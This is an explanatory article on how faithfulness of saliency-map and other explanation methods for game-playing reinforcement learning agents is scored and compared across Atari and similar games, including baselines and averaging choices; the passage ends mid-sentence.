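# Reporting how well explanation methods work across many games: per-game results, averages and hidden failures

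## What is scored when an explanation of a game-playing agent is tested

Explainable reinforcement learning is research into why a trained agent acts as it does. The agent is a program that chooses actions based on what is on a screen, and it has learned to do this by trial and error, guided by the points it scored. Much of the work uses video games, above all those of the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s, because each game is a small, self-contained task with its own rules, screen and scoring. An explanation method is a procedure for finding what in the input led the agent to its action. For agents that work from images, it usually produces a picture of the screen with the important parts highlighted.

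Such a picture can look convincing and still be wrong about the agent, so researchers test it by hiding parts of the screen, running the agent on what is left and recording how its output changes. They do this in a handful of games and often reduce the results to a single average. Whether that average is meaningful depends partly on what the score measures in each game, and researchers can choose from several scores.

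### What the agent computes

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the standard terms. At each step the agent is in a state, chooses an action, receives a reward (here, points) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The state value is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action value, q(x, a), is the total it can expect if it first takes action a on screen x and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the action value of every available action, and a trained agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

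Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used DQN agents for four games. Each agent received the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. It output a short list of action values.

Action values are awkward for anyone who wants to explain a choice, because they mix how good the situation is with how good the action is. Huber and colleagues saw values around 1 in some Pac-Man states and around 50 in others, which tells nobody which way the agent prefers to turn. So they also scored the advantage, meaning how much better one action is than the state's average:

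advantage(x, a) = q(x, a) − average of q over all actions on screen x

The textbook version of the advantage subtracts the state value. For an agent that always takes its best action, the state value equals the best action value, so the advantage of the chosen action would always be zero. Subtracting the plain average instead avoids this.

### One frame of Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In an example frame, the ball is falling towards the lower left, the paddle is too far to the right, and the agent moves left. A saliency map gives each pixel a number for its importance to that choice. One simple way to make the map is to slide a small black patch across the frame and record how far the value of "left" falls at each position. The numbers might be high on the ball and the near end of the paddle, moderate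 around a gap in the bricks, and close to zero in the empty black background.

A mask turns the map into something testable. The tester keeps the most important pixels visible, say the top quarter, and covers the rest. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, write the covering as a blend, pixel by pixel, where m runs from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep):

masked screen = m × original screen + (1 − m) × fill

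The fill is whatever replaces a hidden pixel. It can be black, the game's background, an average colour, a blurred copy of the screen or random noise, and the choice matters a good deal.

### The formulas, worked through for one state

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness roughly as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects what the model does with a particular input. Nobody has a list of the pixels that drove a decision, so the usual tests rely on the agent's behaviour instead.

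Write x for the full screen, R for the marked part, and s for a number that expresses how strongly the agent supports the action under explanation. The tester fixes that action once, on the full screen, and s keeps tracking it even if the agent would do something else on a masked screen. The number can be a probability, an action value or an advantage. Two of the scores come from DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed them in 2020 for models that read text:

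sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it measures how much worse the agent does when it sees only the part of the input that the explanation marked. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because the agent should do worse when that part is removed.

Action agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of test states in which the agent picks the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. Zuo and colleagues call it accuracy. Insertion and deletion scores don't use a fixed mask. For insertion, the tester starts from a fully covered screen, restores pixels in order of importance, plots s after each step and takes the area under the curve. A high area is good. Deletion goes from the full screen to the covered one, and a low area is good. Huber and colleagues restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2%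 of the screen. They left out deletion because they thought it was too similar to the way sliding-patch methods build their maps.

This example uses the Breakout frame again, with invented action values. The mask keeps the top-ranked quarter of the pixels, which includes the ball and the paddle but not the bricks.

| Screen given to the agent | Left | Stay | Fire | Right | Average | Advantage of left |
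|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Marked quarter only | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Everything but the marked quarter | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Fully covered | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

If s is the advantage, sufficiency is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, which are both good scores. The agent still moves left when it has only the marked quarter, so this state counts as an agreement. For insertion, suppose the advantage of "left" is 0.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 as the tester restores the screen a quarter at a time. The area under straight lines through those points is 0.775. For deletion, suppose the sequence is 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0, which gives an area of 0.175.

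If s is instead the action value and everything else stays the same, sufficiency becomes 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6 and comprehensiveness 6.0 − 5.2 = 0.8, so the same mask looks poor. The mask hides the bricks, and with no bricks in view the agent expects fewer points whichever way it moves. The mask adequately explains why the agent went left, but it leaves out most of what determines how well the agent expects to do. Huber and colleagues also found, in real agents, that the methods that did best on action values were often not the ones that did best on advantages.

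Action agreement also has a weakness, because masks that hide very little can score well on it. Zuo and colleagues tested RISE, a method that covers the screen with many random patterns and averages the results, on the submarine game Seaquest. Its maps were almost flat, with a sparseness of 1.4% on a scale where 0 means that every pixel gets equal weight, but action agreement was still 92.0%. Such a score is hard to interpret without the size of the mask.

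The choice of fill also affects the scores. When Zuo and colleagues varied it for their own method, VisionMask, on Super Mario Bros, the insertion score was 67.5% with the game's background as fill and 51.7% with black. For deletion, where lower is better, black scored 16.8% and the background 20.4%. VisionMask also uses the fill while learning to draw its maps, so some of this difference probably comes from the maps rather than the test. But an agent that never saw a half-black screen in training may react to the unfamiliar image as well as to the missing information, and no score of this kind separates the two effects. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) repeats an older warning from image classification that such scores need not track the factors that actually produced a decision.

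From here on, sufficiency means the drop in s, but other papers use the word differently. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use it to mean that two inputs with the same explanation should get the same outcome. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call that property consistency. Their own "sufficiency" is more demanding. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph as savannah, then every photograph with a zebra in it should get that label, whatever explanation it has. Both properties are measured as probabilities over many inputs, and higher is better. Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that such measures depend on which inputs turn up in practice, so a new setting may call for a new assessment.

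### Two valid scores can rank the same explanations in opposite order

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness score into a set of comparisons (which altered inputs the tester tries), an assessment of each (what counts as a good response) and an aggregation rule (how the assessments become one number). Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with the marked part removed, and assesses the drop in s. Insertion makes one comparison per restoration step, assesses the level of s at each and takes the mean. The researchers rebuild eight published criteria this way, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They argue that the scores are not rough measures of one underlying quantity, so more careful measurement would not make them agree.

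A toy model with four input features is enough to prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. The model scores 20 when all four features are present. One explanation marks features 2 and 3, and another marks features 3 and 4. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the marked features are kept, so lower is better. Features 2 and 3 alone score 7, a drop of 13, while features 3 and 4 alone score 6, a drop of 14, so the first explanation wins. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the marked features are removed, so higher is better. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, a drop of 15, while removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1, a drop of 19, so the second explanation wins. The example has no noise, and adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

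The conflict arises because people can read a mask in two ways: the agent needs only what the mask keeps, or the agent cannot do without it. If a game shows the remaining oxygen as both a bar and a number, a mask that keeps only the bar can have excellent sufficiency and terrible comprehensiveness, since the agent can still read the number once the bar is gone. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle which reading to use, and that whoever runs the test has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

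Their detailed case concerns notices that tell people why a bank refused them credit, and they do not discuss games. The formulas still apply easily to games because they need only a fixed model and a number to track. Action agreement fits these formulas less well because it compares the agent's whole list of actions rather than the support for one of them. For games, the claim that "method A is more faithful than method B" is therefore incomplete unless it names the score.

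### Why each game needs its own random baseline

An action agreement score of 80% in some game could be very good or worthless, depending on what a saliency map made of random numbers scores in the same game under the same test. That score is called the random baseline.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how many actions the agent has and how often it takes each one. If the action on the masked screen is unrelated to the action on the full screen, the expected agreement is the sum, over all actions, of the share of full screens on which the agent takes that action times the share of masked screens on which it does. When all actions are equally common, this is 25% for the four actions of Breakout and under 6% for a game that uses all eighteen combinations of the Atari joystick and button. But agents rarely use their actions equally. An agent in a driving game might accelerate in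 80% of states and also whenever it can see very little, in which case a map that conveys nothing would score 80%.

Scores based on s also depend on how the agent behaves when the screen is covered, so the same score can be better than chance in one game and worse in another. In the invented Breakout frame, the advantage of "left" was 0.0 with the whole screen covered. A random map might give 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 as the pixels return, for an insertion area of 0.375, well below the real map's 0.775. In another game, the agent might already favour the chosen action on a covered screen, with an advantage of 0.7. If a random map there gave 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its area would be 0.8125, and a method that scored 0.775 would have done worse than chance.

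Random maps can get very different insertion scores from one agent to another. Huber and colleagues measured this baseline in four games, with the advantage as s. With random noise as fill, it was −0.76 in Breakout, −0.22 in Pac-Man, 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders. With black as fill, all four baselines lay between 0.06 and 0.16. Under random noise, RISE scored 0.85 in Breakout, which was 1.61 above the baseline. A version of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the agent's reactions when groups of pixels go missing, scored 0.87 in Space Invaders, which was 0.02 below the baseline. Scores for individual states varied widely around all these means, and 0.02 is no real difference, but someone comparing only the raw scores would have thought the two results equally good.

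This problem came up earlier in research on text models. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) introduced the "null difference", the gap in a model's output between the full input and an empty one. The gap depends on how common each class is in the data and on the biases the model has learned. The paper recommends rescaling sufficiency and comprehensiveness by this gap and being wary of comparing raw scores across models. This advice matters for games because each game normally has its own agent, so a table of results across games also compares different models.

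The rescaling itself transfers less well. Huber and colleagues tried a similar rescaling on Pac-Man, stretching every insertion curve to start at 0 and end at 1. Across 28 variants of the sliding-patch method, the standard deviation of the advantage score rose from between 0.84 and 1.42 to between 9.45 and 165.20. The agents sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one. In those states, the null difference (the real screen's value minus the covered screen's) is negative, and dividing by it turns the curve upside down. When the difference is close to zero, dividing by it inflates the score. Subtracting the game's random baseline from its mean score looks safer because it involves no division.

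### States, episodes, training runs, games

The aggregation rule of Shanklin and colleagues covers the comparisons made at one input, but a published score for a method involves several more rounds of averaging. Each state belongs to an episode, which is one play of the game from start to end. Each episode belongs to a training run, which is one agent trained from one random starting point, or seed; the same settings with another seed give another agent. Each run belongs to a game. Researchers average at each level, or skip one without mentioning it.

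Skipping a level of averaging can change the score. Suppose action agreement is 95% in an episode of 900 states and 45% in an episode of 100 states. Pooling the states gives 90%, while averaging the two episodes gives 70%. The pooled figure describes a typical state, and the average over episodes describes a typical episode. If the shorter episode ended early because the agent made a bad mistake, it may be the one most worth explaining.

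Neighbouring states are also nearly identical. When an agent receives the last four frames as input, each state shares most of that input with the state before it, so 1,000 states from continuous play provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent states. Huber and colleagues used a stream of 1,000 states per game, which is more than is usual in the field. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as producing maps for a single trained agent on a few state-action pairs and inspecting them by eye.

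The 1,000 states in each game came from a single agent, and these agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Frostbite and Pac-Man badly. A method's poor score in Frostbite may therefore be due to the game itself, the agent's weak play, or the one seed used to train it. Collecting another thousand states from the same agent would not show which of these was the cause.

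## Comparisons of explanation methods scored game by game

Most published comparisons of explanation methods are limited to one agent per game. Several report a separate score for every game, but the scores vary so much that it is hard to say which method is best, even within a single paper.

Huber and colleagues ran one of the first game-by-game comparisons of saliency map methods. They tested five methods and a random map on their four DQN agents. The scores in their 2022 journal article match those in the 2021 preprint.

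### How the five methods disturb the screen

All five methods alter part of the screen, rerun the agent and attribute the change in its output to the altered pixels. They differ in how they alter the pixels and which outputs they track.

Occlusion sensitivity is the sliding-patch method from the Breakout example. Here the patch is a black square of two by two pixels, and the method tracks only the value of the chosen action.

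Noise sensitivity, which Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents in 2018, blurs small circles instead of blacking them out. It also tracks every action:

importance = ½ × sum over all actions of (change in action value)²

A circle can therefore look important because blurring it changed the value of an action that the agent was never going to take.

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) in 2020 to deal with this problem. It converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and computes two numbers for each altered screen. The first, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's share. The second, K, is 1 if the other actions keep their shares relative to one another and gets closer to 0 the more those shares shift. The importance combines the two:

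importance = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A pixel with a Δp of 0.5 scores 0.67 if K is 1 but only 0.33 if K is 0.25. SARFA therefore gives lower scores to pixels whose removal also changes how the agent rates the other actions. The formula works with any way of altering the screen, and Huber and colleagues used small black circles.

For RISE, the researchers used 1,000 random patterns, each a coarse eight-by-eight grid with about half the cells open. A pixel's importance is the average value of the chosen action over all the patterns, weighted toward those that leave the pixel visible.

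LIME groups neighbouring pixels that look alike into "superpixels". It blacks out different combinations of them and fits a linear model whose weights give each superpixel's importance. The explanations depend heavily on how the pixels are grouped, so Huber and colleagues tried three grouping algorithms: Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC. Counting each version of LIME separately, they compared seven variants of the five methods.

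To choose the settings, they tested 4,918 combinations on ten states, which seem to have come from Pac-Man alone. For each method, they kept the combination with the best insertion scores among those that took no more than three seconds per map. The time limit hurt some methods. Occlusion had a tuning score of 6.76 with a one-pixel patch, but this took 11 seconds per map, so they used a two-pixel patch, which scored 2.33. The published scores therefore compare the methods under a time limit, after tuning on probably only one of the four games and on the same kind of score as the final test.

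### Two fills, two quantities and four games

Huber and colleagues gave each map four insertion scores, one for each combination of what they tracked (the advantage or the value of the chosen action) and how they hid pixels (with random noise or black). They divided the action value by its value on the full screen and used the result as a measure of state value. The table gives the highest score in each case, with the random map's score in brackets.

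| Game | State value, noise fill | State value, black fill | Advantage, noise fill | Advantage, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) |
| Frostbite | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | Random map 0.40 | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) |
| Space Invaders | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | Random map 0.89 | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |
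| Breakout | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) |

Without the Breakout row, the table looks fairly orderly. SARFA does best on advantage when the fill is black, and RISE does best on state value when the fill is noise. It also makes sense that different methods do best on the two quantities. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, while the other methods often did. The display is a good guide to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. SARFA scored only 0.83 on state value with black fill in Pac-Man, far behind occlusion.

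The scores' dependence on the fill is harder to justify. With noise as the fill, 35 of the 56 scores (seven variants, two quantities, four games) were below the random map's score, compared with only two with black. The methods that did well with black fill had also used black to draw their maps, so Huber and colleagues redrew the occlusion maps with a grey patch and the SARFA maps with blur. For occlusion in Pac-Man, the change raised the state-value score under noise from 0.54 to 2.98 and cut the score under black from 3.08 to 0.32. The random map scored 0.85 under noise and 0.53 under black, so each version of occlusion beat it under only one of the two fills.

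A likely reason is that black and grey patches affect a game with a black background differently. A black patch deletes an object if there is one and does nothing otherwise. A grey patch also adds something new to empty space, as random noise does, so the two maps show how the agent reacts to different kinds of damage.

The redrawn maps also scored higher than the random map in the two games it had won. In Frostbite, on advantage with noise fill, SARFA with blur scored 0.73 and occlusion with grey 0.66, against 0.40 for the random map. In Space Invaders the new scores were 1.02 and 1.04 against 0.89, a small gap given that scores for single states had a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 4.2. The random map's earlier wins, against seven variants that mostly suited another fill, therefore don't mean that every saliency method fails in these two games.

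Breakout is an exception to most of these patterns. A LIME variant came first on three of the four scores, with a different grouping algorithm each time, and LIME with SLIC was first or second on all four. Switching occlusion to grey helped greatly in the other games, but in Breakout it left occlusion's state-value score under noise about the same (−0.72 before, −0.83 after). Scores for single states also varied more in Breakout than in the other games. The paper does not explain these differences. The agent's skill alone is unlikely to be the reason, since the Space Invaders agent was also a strong player. Breakout's wall of bricks may suit a method that hides whole blocks, but this is a guess.

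LIME's score of 7.48 in Breakout, the highest in the table, does not clearly show that LIME found the right pixels. Each state-value curve is divided by the agent's value for the real screen, so it ends at exactly 1 when the whole screen is restored. An average height of 7.48 means either that the agent valued the partly restored screens at more than seven times the real one, or that a few states with real values close to zero inflated the average.

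Huber and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, taken from research on image classifiers. They replaced the agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot depend much on what the agent learned. Most methods passed, but the maps from noise sensitivity changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The cause was the method's formula, which adds up changes over all actions. When the researchers changed it to track only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. The fault was in the method and not in any one game, and the researchers would not have located it from an insertion score alone.

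They concluded that none of the methods shows in general which region mattered most for a decision. In Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black circles finds the objects whose presence affected the choice of action, while occlusion with black finds those whose presence affected the agent's estimate of its prospects. They advised researchers to choose a question first and then tune a method to it.

### A network trained to draw the mask

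VisionMask, which Zuo and colleagues posted in November 2024 and revised in 2025, does not alter the screen again for every map. They trained a second neural network, of a type built for outlining objects in photographs, to draw the maps directly. It takes a screen and returns one map for each action the agent could take. The agent's own weights stay fixed. During training, the researchers blended each map with the screen, ran the agent on the result and adjusted the map-drawing network to reduce a loss with three parts:

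- The action loss is low when the map for the chosen action leads the agent to that action and the maps for other actions do not.
- The complement loss is low when the agent, given only what the mask hides, spreads its probability evenly over all actions.
- The area loss keeps the mask close to a set fraction of the screen, because a mask that kept everything would satisfy the other two parts.

This amounts to training VisionMask for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are also roughly what the test measures, so it has an advantage over methods that weren't trained for them. VisionMask also benefits if neighbouring frames of the same episode were split between the training set (80% of the recorded states) and the test set (10%), because many test screens would then be near copies of training screens. Explainer, which Stalder and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2022, is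 another trained method in the comparison and has some of the same advantages.

The table gives action agreement for all six methods, with sparseness in brackets, both in percent. Higher sparseness means that the map concentrates its weight on fewer pixels.

| Method | Super Mario Bros | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 (98) | 88.1 (90) | 90.1 (98) | 84.5 (97) | 72.1 (96) | 77.8 (81) |
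| RISE | 80.5 (2) | 90.3 (0.5) | 92.0 (1) | 92.6 (0.6) | 83.8 (0.5) | 82.5 (0.6) |
| Noise sensitivity | 16.9 (63) | 27.4 (83) | 44.6 (75) | 46.1 (57) | 75.2 (62) | 92.7 (84) |
| SARFA | 16.9 (66) | 27.9 (77) | 44.8 (75) | 42.4 (67) | 76.1 (67) | 97.6 (83) |
| Explainer | 92.2 (81) | 90.2 (81) | 95.3 (98) | 97.6 (81) | 84.2 (66) | 95.0 (84) |
| VisionMask | 95.9 (82) | 98.7 (80) | 99.6 (98) | 98.7 (90) | 87.8 (48) | 98.1 (85) |

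VisionMask comes first in every game, but its lead varies widely. SARFA looks useless in Super Mario Bros, where it trails VisionMask by 79 points, but nearly perfect in Highway, a simple motorway-driving simulator, where it trails by half a point.

RISE draws nearly flat maps in every game, as it did in Seaquest. Its sparseness never exceeds 2%, yet its agreement is above 80% in all six games and higher than SARFA's in five of them. Multiplying a screen by a nearly constant map only dims it or washes it out, so the agent still sees everything and acts much as before. In Seaquest, LIME and RISE are two points apart on agreement, but LIME's map leaves out most of the screen. RISE also has the best robustness score in every game, but that means little when a map is almost the same everywhere.

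### Is it the game or the agent?

SARFA fails in Super Mario Bros and works in Highway, but this difference may not come from the games alone, because the agents differ too. Zuo and colleagues used agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that learns the probability of each action directly, in Super Mario Bros, Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. They used DQN agents in Highway and in VizDoom, a 3D shooting game. SARFA's agreement is at most 44.8% in the four PPO games and at least 76.1% in the two DQN games. Noise sensitivity has the same gap.

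The PPO and DQN agents also differ in other ways. The four PPO agents came already trained from public collections and received colour images, while the researchers trained the two DQN agents themselves on greyscale images. The input size and the fill also vary. SARFA could suit DQN agents because its formula starts from action values, or Highway could simply be easy to mask because its screen shows a few rectangles on a grey road. Six games with one agent each are not enough to tell. Training both kinds of agent in the same game would test this directly.

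The type of agent affects the scores too. In Highway, all six methods have insertion scores between 22.1% and 25.8% and deletion scores between 19.8% and 20.9%. The agent has five actions, so equal probabilities would be 20% each. A DQN agent does not produce probabilities, so the test has to calculate them from its action values. If those values are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal, even if the agent consistently picks the same action. That would explain how SARFA can agree with the agent 97.6% of the time in Highway and still have an insertion score of only 25.6%.

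The comparison has no random map, so the low scores are hard to interpret. If the seven actions in Super Mario Bros were equally common, chance agreement would be about 14%, not far below SARFA's 16.9%. Noise sensitivity also scores 16.9% there, and the two methods are within half a point of each other in Enduro and Seaquest. Their formulas differ, but they could score this closely because they mark the same pixels. Or both masks may hide so much that the agent keeps taking one default action, in which case the score mostly measures how common that action is. A random map with the same sparseness would help distinguish these two possibilities.

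Both comparisons so far include Pac-Man, but they rank SARFA differently. Huber and colleagues found that SARFA scored best on advantage with black fill, well ahead of RISE (1.70 against 0.21). In the VisionMask table, SARFA has the lowest agreement of all six methods in this game, and RISE scores more than twice as high. Zuo and colleagues used a different agent, a blue fill and a blended mask. Even in their own results, SARFA beats RISE on deletion in Ms. Pac-Man (18.8% against 26.2%, where lower is better) but scores far worse on insertion (15.6% against 45.7%, where higher is better). A claim that SARFA works in Pac-Man therefore means little unless the agent and the test are specified.

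### Predicting the action from the explanation

Other studies test whether an explanation is good enough to predict what the agent will do. Researchers build a simple predictor from the explanation and count how often its action matches the agent's, without hiding any part of the screen.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the predictor from saliency scores. For each object on the screen, such as a food pellet, they found the action that the object supported most. They then predicted the most common of these actions among the objects within a certain distance of the player. They chose the distance that gave the highest agreement, which slightly inflates every method's score. The table shows the results in percent for occlusion, SARFA and three methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny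 changes in each input.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid input | 66 | 52 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Pac-Man, image input | 40 | 34 | 33 | 38 | 32 |
| Space Invaders | 34 | 35 | 38 | 29 | 27 |
| Breakout | 46 | 34 | 44 | 30 | 38 |

Occlusion scores highest in every game except Space Invaders, where the plain gradient does. Under a second voting rule, which gives nearby objects more weight instead of cutting off at a distance, the smoothed gradient scores highest in Space Invaders, with 33%. In the grid version of Pac-Man, the agent sees a small map of where everything is and has four possible moves, so uniform guessing would score 25%. The gradient methods barely exceed that. This row again changes both the input and the agent, because the grid agent is a DQN and the image agents learned with A3C, another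 algorithm that learns action probabilities. Either change could explain occlusion's drop from 66% to 40%.

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, studied agents trained with Rainbow, an improved DQN, on thirteen games. They split each screen into sprites, which are connected patches of one colour, and trained a decision tree to predict the agent's action from each sprite's position and speed. The tree serves as the explanation because a person can follow it branch by branch. On episodes outside its training data, the tree matched the agent's action 99.9% of the time in Kung Fu Master, 67.8% in Demon Attack and 58.0% in Boxing. The researchers had expected trouble in Boxing and Demon Attack because both have sprites too complicated for their detection method.

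Some of the scores are probably high in large part because the test episodes repeated much of the training episodes. The two sets differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move. In Space Invaders, the tree scored 78.9% in cross-validation on the training episodes and 99.5% on the test episodes, which would be odd unless the test episodes closely resembled some of the training ones. When the researchers made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, accuracy on new episodes was 65.3% in Space Invaders and 72.6% in Seaquest, but 96.3% in Breakout.

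A tree can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. To check for this, Sieusahai and Guzdial took the sprites that mattered most to a larger set of trees, changed their features in the way that most reduced support for the original action, and ran the agent on the altered state. The agent changed its action in 94.6% of cases in Ms. Pac-Man, 40.6% in Asterix, and 72% on average over the thirteen games. A game could score well on one test and poorly on the other. In Asterix the tree predicted 95.7% of the agent's actions on new episodes, yet changing the important sprites usually left the agent's action unchanged. In Boxing the tree predicted poorly, but the agent changed its action in 86.0% of cases. They report no figure for random changes to the sprites, so it is hard to judge how low 40.6% is.

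*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent's action by pointing to similar situations. Its model compares the current screen with a few dozen typical ones, called prototypes, and each prototype adds evidence for or against each action in proportion to its similarity. For example, Mario jumps at a green pipe because the screen resembles earlier ones in which he jumped. The model matched the agent's action in 95% of states in Pong, 96% in Seaquest, and 93% and 95% in two levels of Super Mario Bros.

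These figures include long stretches in which the agent repeats the same action. Ragodos and colleagues therefore ran a second test on only the states in which the action differs from the one before, since those are usually the ones that need explaining. Agreement fell to 84% in Pong, 87% in Seaquest and 89% in the later Mario level, but rose slightly to 94% in the first Mario level. They also trained an ordinary image-recognition network, without prototypes, to imitate the same agents. It scored 80% on these states in Pong and 99% in Seaquest. Using prototypes therefore lowered agreement by about twelve points in Seaquest but did not lower it in Pong.

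All three studies measure how well a stand-in model predicts the agent's actions. Their percentages are not comparable with VisionMask's, which measure agreement on masked screens, although papers call both measures fidelity.

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize such comparisons by releasing trained agents, recorded states, explanation methods and scoring code for six games. The agent receives images in Breakout and Pong, and a list of numbers in Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty. The list ranges from 4 numbers in Cart Pole to 520 in the basketball game. Four of the scores measure faithfulness. Two compare the agent's actions before and after masking the important or the unimportant inputs, and the other two measure how much the output changes when those inputs change slightly. Five of the methods, including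 SARFA, work on both kinds of input. Sharing agents and code removes many of the differences that make the Pac-Man results hard to reconcile. However, the effect of the game still can't be separated from the effect of the agent, because each game comes with only one agent, and the basketball agent again uses a different learning algorithm from the rest.

### Splitting the scores by question

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (May 2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues tested written explanations and broke the results down by what the user had asked. They used only Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning, and trained three agents with different rewards. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A large language model with access to several explanation tools then answered questions about the agents. In their proposed method, FAX, the language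 model breaks its draft answer into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent, and removes those that fail.

A language model used each answer to predict what the agent would do in five edited states. The answer's score was the share of predictions that were correct when the researchers ran the agent. Each type of question had 10 or 11 scenarios.

| Question | Raw output of explanation tools | Language model with tools, no testing of claims | FAX |
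|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it do this? | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| What would it do if …? | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| What is its plan? | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| When would it act differently? | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

FAX did best on all four question types, but its score ranged from 0.35 to 0.54. Of the two simpler approaches, raw tool output did better on "why" questions and the language model did better on "what if" questions. This difference is barely visible in their averages, 0.20 and 0.17. The study also rated the untested answers as fluent and relevant, so a reader would have had little warning that most of the predictions drawn from them were false.

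The scores have several weaknesses. The evaluator draws its five predictions from the answer, so an answer that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than a more ambitious one. The same language model wrote and evaluated the answers, and no human readers took part. In a check with a smaller model from the same family, scores were lower but FAX still came first. With only about ten scenarios per type, the exact order of the four types is also uncertain.

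Still, the design avoids one problem of the game-by-game tables, because it varies the agent and keeps the game the same. In one example, two of the agents take the same action in the same state for different reasons. An explanation based only on general knowledge of Crafter would be the same for both, so it could not be right about both.

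## What the mean and other summaries do to the same per-game scores

The averages in the Crafter study hid differences between types of question. Averages over games can hide more, because scores often vary widely from game to game and may not be in comparable units. Researchers can choose from several other summaries, and their choice can change which method ranks first on the same scores.

### Eight summaries and what they discard

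Suppose researchers test a method in M games and get one score per game, x₁ to x_M, where higher is better.

| Summary | Calculation | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + x_M) / M | The spread: one very high score can make up for several low ones |
| Median | The middle score, or the mean of the middle two | The size of all the other scores |
| Interquartile mean | The mean of the middle half of the scores | The lowest and highest quarters |
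| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × x_M)^(1/M) | Absolute differences: only ratios count |
| Average rank | (r₁ + … + r_M) / M, where r is the method's place in each game | The size of every win and every defeat |
| Minimum | The lowest score | Every game but one |
| Share of games above the random baseline | Number of games where x is above the random map's score, divided by M | The margin over the random map |
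| Performance profile | For each threshold t, the number of games where x is above t, divided by M | Only which game each score came from |

The mean is the score to expect in a game picked at random from those tested. A gain of five points raises it by the same amount in any game. The geometric mean depends on percentage changes instead, so a rise from 10 to 11 counts as much as a rise from 80 to 88. Low scores pull down the harmonic mean, which is the number of games M divided by the sum of 1/x over all games, even more than they pull down the geometric mean. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) argues that anyone who uses a mean to rank things should first decide which kind of change matters. In computer design, Nematallah's field, the choice can affect what people buy. Among test results for over 9,000 computers, one machine has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than another,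 but the other's harmonic mean is 19% higher.

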